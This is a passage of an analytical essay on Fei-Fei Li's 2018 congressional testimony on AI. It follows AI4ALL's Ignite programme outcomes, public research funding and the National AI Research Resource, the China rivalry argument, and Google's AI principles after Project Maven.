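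On 26 June 2019, exactly a year after Li testified, the House Science Committee held a follow-up hearing on the societal and ethical implications of AI. The witnesses included Whittaker, who had helped write the main critique, and Buolamwini, who had helped produce the main evidence.

Women were still underrepresented in AI after both hearings. Li wrote in 2018 that women held a third of high-tech jobs and that 13% of AI companies had female chief executives. In 2024 the Berlin think tank Interface estimated that women made up 22% of AI professionals worldwide and held fewer than 14% of senior executive roles in AI. These figures count different groups, so they cannot show a trend, but women will probably not reach parity by the end of Li's 20 years.

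### From summer camps to Ignite

Li wanted to start early because girls tended to lose interest in science and technology at around 15. She wrote that this was usually because they lacked peers and role models who looked like them. Brockman told Esty that OpenAI had begun mentoring people from underrepresented backgrounds and said, as encouragement, that it was "actually very easy" to turn newcomers to machine learning into first-class researchers. If he was right, a company that wanted a more diverse workforce could train adults now instead of waiting ten years for teenagers.

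AI4ALL has moved from teenagers to higher education, according to its *Report of Independent Auditors and Financial Statements*. Its main programme is now Ignite, a free online course for undergraduates. Students spend 13 weeks building an AI project together and seven weeks preparing for job applications and technical interviews. AI4ALL has enrolled more than 2,000 students from over 170 colleges since 2024.

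Ignite is a sensible programme, but it tests a different idea from the one Li presented to Congress. It can do little for a girl who gave up on computing at 15. It may help a computer science student who would otherwise not get a first internship, but that problem is closer to AI Now's concerns than to Li's.

Ignite reaches the groups it is meant for. AI4ALL's *From Access to Advancement* (2026), which covers July 2024 to December 2025, reports 3,092 applications and 1,504 acceptances. Of the students, 59% were women or nonbinary, 55% were Black, Latino or Indigenous, and 71% received financial aid for college. By contrast, the first Stanford camp had no low-income, African American or Latino students.

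The share of students who completed their project rose from 38.3% in autumn 2024 to 72.9% in summer 2025. AI4ALL credits a better introduction to the course and changes to its design, which may well have helped. But students also have more free time in summer, so comparing one summer with another would be fairer.

After the programme, 152 of 233 alumni who answered a survey had secured internships, or 65.2%. AI4ALL breaks this down by group and gives the change since 2024, from which the earlier rates follow:

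| Group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Black, Latina or Indigenous women and nonbinary students | 37.2% | 49.0% |
| Other Black, Latino or Indigenous students | 43.7% | 65.7% |
| Other women and nonbinary students | 53.5% | 67.9% |
| Everyone else | 63.9% | 81.1% |

AI4ALL's heading for these results, "Every Group Gained Ground on Internships", is true, but the gap between the top and bottom rows also grew, from 26.7 to 32.1 percentage points. With only 233 answers split four ways, that increase could easily be chance. The gap itself is too large to dismiss. People who had taken the same course had unequal success with employers, in the direction AI Now would have predicted.

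AI4ALL claims that its graduates "get hired at 2x national rate". In a 2025 poll of its alumni, 68% had found a tech internship or a full-time job, which AI4ALL compares with a national figure of 30% for recent college graduates who get jobs in their field. The comparison favours AI4ALL in several ways. An internship is easier to get than a permanent job, and many Ignite students are still at college, where internships are a normal part of a computing degree. The national figure covers graduates of all subjects. AI4ALL also selected its students from motivated applicants, and alumni who had found work had more reason to answer the poll.

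As with the first camp, the applicants who were not admitted would make a much better comparison group. In 2025 AI4ALL put 604 of them on a waiting list, and its chief executive, Bo Young Lee, writes that they were "every bit as motivated and ready" as the students it admitted. If so, the difference between the two groups' internship rates would be a fair first estimate of Ignite's effect on those rates.

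Li's original idea has gone even longer without such a test. The 2024–25 report features Aarzu Gupta, who attended the Stanford camp in 2017 as a high school sophomore and is now a machine learning engineer at Apple. She says she would probably not be where she is without AI4ALL. She may be right, but AI4ALL chose to feature her because she succeeded. The federal government was not checking its own programmes properly either. Persons told Rosen that the body overseeing the federal plan for science and technology education had not reported how many people from underrepresented groups took part, although the law required it to, so Congress would have struggled to tell whether the outreach it already funded was working.

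AI4ALL reported revenue of $1.37 million in 2025, down from $3.37 million in 2024, while its spending rose from $2.58 million to $3.43 million. The fall in revenue looks worse than it is because AI4ALL records a pledge as revenue when the donor makes it, so one large gift can raise one year's total and make the next year look weak. But the 2025 total also includes a one-off tax credit of about $444,000 and about $312,000 in donated services. Contributions alone fell from $2.98 million to $0.50 million. At the end of 2025 the organisation had $2.74 million in cash, down from $4.83 million a year earlier.

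In its 2024–25 report, AI4ALL planned to expand Ignite and run it only in summer from 2026. It has since announced that Ignite, which has 604 people on its waiting list, will have no cohort in 2027. AI4ALL says it is rethinking the programme and gives no other reason.

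## Public investment and the limits of private control

Li wanted the government to fund AI research as well as diversity outreach. She wrote that AI is "too important to be owned by private interests alone" and that publicly funded research could give it a transparent, ethical foundation. As the word "alone" suggests, she wanted the government to make sure that AI research also happened outside company laboratories, not to take those laboratories over.

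She gave three reasons. Public research can be more open than company research. Universities have philosophers and social scientists on the same campus as their engineers, so they are well placed to study what AI does to people. And both sectors need a growing supply of trained people. She asked for different things from each part of society:

- Government should discuss AI as seriously as nuclear technology or biotech, learn much more about it in all three branches, and fund research and education.
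- Universities should bring computer science together with the humanities and social sciences, through shared classes, institutes and projects.
- Companies should balance their duty to shareholders against their obligations to users and society, adopt ethical policies, and work with outsiders who study AI's effects.

Li named no sum, agency or bill. The only dollar figures in her written testimony come from a market forecast that spending on AI would rise from $12 billion in 2017 to $57.6 billion in 2021. Carbonell was much more specific. In the printed record of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, he suggested charging companies about $30,000 for each H-1B visa, a temporary work visa for skilled foreigners. At 100,000 new visas a year, the fee would raise $3 billion, enough for about 30,000 scholarships for American AI students. He also wanted more money for the agencies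 that had supported AI since its early days, and a national AI centre with stable funding.

Li's point about transparency was weaker in 2018 than it is now. Brockman told Debbie Lesko of Arizona that the field's ethos was to publish and that researchers, including those at companies, shared the core work widely. But he added that companies were starting to think about what was too powerful to share. In 2023 OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and the computing power used to train it from its technical report on the model. Public money does not guarantee openness either, since the Pentagon also pays for secret research.

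### What rivalry with China would pay for

Several members saw public investment mainly as a way to stay ahead of other countries. Lamar Smith of Texas, who chaired the full committee, compared spending by China, the European Union and the Pentagon. He gave the totals for different periods, which makes the American figure look worse than it was:

| Spending on AI | Smith's figure | Period | Rough yearly rate |
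|---|---|---|---|
| China | $7 billion | Through 2030 | $0.6 billion |
| European Union, public and private | $24 billion | 2018 to 2020 | $8 billion |
| US Defense Department, unclassified | $600 million | 2016 | $0.6 billion |

On these numbers, China was spending about as much per year as the Pentagon alone, and Carbonell put total annual US government spending on AI research at about $2 billion. But the Chinese figure was probably far too low. Carbonell cited reports that the city of Tianjin had committed $5 billion to an AI industrial park, and that one Chinese ministry had put $430 million into AI-related projects in six months. Smith may well have been right to worry, but his comparison was poor evidence that he was.

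Randy Weber then asked the witnesses to answer yes or no to whether losing dominance in AI would put the United States in "a really bad spot in worldwide competitiveness." Li, Persons and Brockman all said yes, according to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Neither of Li's prepared statements mentions China or any other rival country. Her one-word answer is limited evidence of her views, but the argument she agreed to was different from the one in her prepared statements.

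Li's argument and the fear of China support some of the same spending, such as scholarships and basic research, but they differ on openness. Suppose Congress has $100 million left to spend. It could buy a classified system that finds missile launchers in satellite images, or it could pay 200 university teams $500,000 each to test parole and loan software and publish the results. Fear of China favours the classified system, while Li's argument favours the university research, even though Chinese researchers could read all the results.

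Using Weber's argument to support Li's has a more basic problem. If Google leads the world in AI, so does the United States, and a member who cares only about dominance has no reason to mind that a private company did it. He might also prefer a cheaper policy than research grants, such as immigration. Bill Foster of Illinois said that American dominance in AI was due to immigrants, and Brockman told Lesko that the most important thing was to keep attracting talent from abroad.

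Li later combined the two arguments. In *America's global leadership in human-centered AI can't come from industry alone*, an opinion piece for The Hill, she warned of "digital authoritarianism" and said that America had to lead so that AI would reflect democratic values. In a 2025 policy submission, Stanford HAI, the institute for human-centered AI that she helped found after the hearing, also cited both responsible use and the need for an edge over China. Combining the arguments is probably good politics, but it also makes it harder to object when public funding goes to weapons such as missile launchers.

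### Brockman's objection

Paul Tonko of New York asked what universities needed to excel. Li answered that the science was young and that the government should invest in basic research. This included work on health, education and "AI for good" that industry might neglect. She also wanted students of law and policy to take AI courses.

Brockman agreed, but he doubted that universities could still compete. Companies were doing fundamental research themselves, which he considered unusual for a science, and they paid far more. The best research also needed so much computing power that he did not see how a university could get it. He thought industry was gaining the advantage, though he said this was "not necessarily set in stone".

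His own employer, OpenAI, illustrated the gap in pay. The nonprofit's tax filings showed that it had paid its top researcher more than $1.9 million in 2016. The gap has since grown much wider. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

Brockman's example for computing was OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2. OpenAI had announced it the day before the hearing, and he said it required around 10,000 machines. If each machine cost 50 cents an hour to rent, the cluster would cost $120,000 a day, and a $500,000 research grant would run out in just over four days.

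Yet the government already owned a great deal of computing power. Weber had told the hearing that Summit, a Department of Energy supercomputer, had been ranked the world's fastest the day before. Academics could apply for time on such machines but had to compete with physicists and climate scientists for it, so part of the problem was access to public machines.

Universities can do important work without 10,000 machines, although Brockman was right about the largest systems. *Gender Shades*, for example, needed only 1,270 photos and access to commercial products. Stanford researchers also helped create FlashAttention (2022), a faster way to run a central part of language models, and direct preference optimization (2023), a simpler way to train models on people's preferences. Companies adopted both widely. Li valued universities mainly for their study of AI's effects on people, and access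 to companies' products and data may matter more for that work than a giant cluster.

Pay is harder to fix. Brockman wrote to Jacky Rosen suggesting prizes, fellowships, direct funding of doctoral students and more unrestricted grants. Carbonell warned that universities were "eating our seed corn" by losing the professors who would train the next generation, and admitted that it was not clear how to change the incentives. Gary Palmer of Alabama, who worried about the government's own hiring, proposed scholarships for AI students who agreed to work for the government for four or five years. None of these proposals would match industry salaries, but scholarships with a work requirement would at least delay when industry could hire the recipients.

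### A national research cloud

Li later campaigned to address the computing half of the objection. In late 2019, she and John Etchemendy, her co-director at Stanford HAI, called for a National Research Cloud, according to Stanford RegLab's *Building a National AI Research Resource*. Their proposal, set out in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), would give academics affordable computing, secure access to large government datasets and expert help. To illustrate the cost, they cited Google's Meena chatbot, which took nearly $1.5 million of computing to train. The leaders of 22 universities had agreed to sign a joint letter in support. Stanford held the letter back when the pandemic began, and the universities later submitted it, according to CSIS's *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*.

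This time Li named a sum, proposing $1 billion to $10 billion a year for ten years in a letter of hopes for 2021, *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*. She also predicted that better computing and data would attract and keep academics, and might reverse their move to industry. That seems optimistic, because a student who learns to train large models on public machines becomes more attractive to OpenAI, and the university still can't match the offer. The country does gain a trained person, so the money isn't wasted, but it may do little to keep research out of private hands.

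Companies had little reason to oppose the plan. VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) reported their support for a task force to design it. Congress included the task force in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, and Li became a member. In 2023 the task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the project, by then called the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). That averages about $433 million a year, less than half the lowest yearly rate in Li's proposal.

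In a second article in The Hill, some of Li's Stanford colleagues and their co-authors respond to critics of the plan on both sides. Free-marketeers preferred to give academics credits for commercial cloud services, while sceptics, including AI Now, thought a research cloud would make large technology companies more powerful. AI Now had a point, because someone has to supply the machines. When the government launched a NAIRR pilot in January 2024, Nvidia pledged $30 million in technology and support, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Researchers got computing they would otherwise have lacked, but a public resource that depends on such gifts is poorly suited to reducing private control.

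In *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, her written testimony to a Senate committee in September 2023, Li backed the CREATE AI Act, which would make NAIRR more permanent by establishing it in law. She also called for a "moonshot mentality" and told the senators that only three of 32 significant industry breakthroughs in the previous year had come from academia. Her source, Stanford's AI Index, had counted 32 significant models from industry and three from academia, but the error hardly affects her point.

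The bill did not pass in that Congress. The pilot began instead under an executive order by President Biden, as Stanford University's *Legislation bolsters public AI research efforts* (2023) describes. It was due to expire in January 2026, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) is now making NAIRR permanent, according to Kelley's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). But at a later House hearing, a sponsor of the CREATE AI Act said it "would codify NAIRR", as Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* records. The programme therefore still lacked a statute of its own, which made it easier for an administration to end.

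The money is also modest. In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, to lead NAIRR's operations centre (Bruch 2026). The award pays for coordination and management, not research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. In August NSF had announced a separate $100 million programme for state and regional AI computing hubs. These sums are not NAIRR's whole budget, because other agencies and companies contribute resources. Still, even if NSF spent the entire $100 million in one year, that would be a tenth of the minimum Li proposed and the same as one of the bonuses Altman described.

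Total federal spending on AI research is larger, but still far below private investment. According to a House Science Committee hearing charter, the federal government spent $2.9 billion in 2022, while private investment was $47.4 billion. The Senate AI Working Group set a goal of at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

There is no good evidence linking these developments to the June 2018 hearing. Li does not mention it in her 2020 call, her letter, her opinion piece on the task force or her Senate testimony. Stanford University's article comes closest, referring to "a number of" congressional testimonies without naming them. In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (2023), the House Science Committee's later chairman took pride in the committee's passage of the National AI Initiative Act but did not connect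 the law to the 2018 hearing. The research cloud also had many other supporters, including a national security commission led by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. Brockman, rather than Li, raised the shortage of computing power before the subcommittees.

### Google's principles

Li's requests to companies relied on their goodwill. She was happy to report that some had published guidelines with ethical boundaries, though she called this "just a start". She did not name any companies. Google, where she worked at the time, had published its AI principles on 7 June, 19 days before she testified.

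Google wrote its AI principles after a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter against Google's involvement, and the company decided not to renew the contract. The principles ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work.

Li had a personal connection to the dispute. In late May the New York Times had published an email in which she urged colleagues to avoid "at all costs" any mention of AI when announcing the contract. She warned that weaponised AI was "red meat to the media". She also wrote that she and the head of Google Cloud had been talking about "humanistic AI", and that she would be "super careful to protect these very positive images".

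That last remark is the best evidence that her job weakened her testimony. Nine months before she presented human-centered AI to Congress as an ethical framework, she described a very similar phrase as an image for Google to protect. In her testimony, she praised company guidelines without saying that her employer had just written some under pressure from its staff. Her call for public research did not go much against Google's interests either, since the company later backed the research cloud bill.

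Unlike most academics, Li had seen from the inside how a company handles an ethical dispute. That experience may explain why she thought guidelines were only a start and wanted universities and governments to study AI independently. Her printed biography listed her job at the company. Other companies had published principles too, and Brockman had brought a copy of OpenAI's charter to the hearing. Li's concern about publicity does not prove that she lacked ethical concerns, since she had also stated her opposition to weaponised AI.

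The experience probably informed her views, but Congress got little benefit from it. She could have told the members what made Google change course and whether a published principle would have stopped the contract. No member asked, although the emails had been public for almost four weeks.

Google could change its principles without anyone's permission. In February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, it removed the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance. Two of its executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, which is close to what Weber had asked the witnesses to endorse. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model, so Google entered 2026 as a prominent military supplier.
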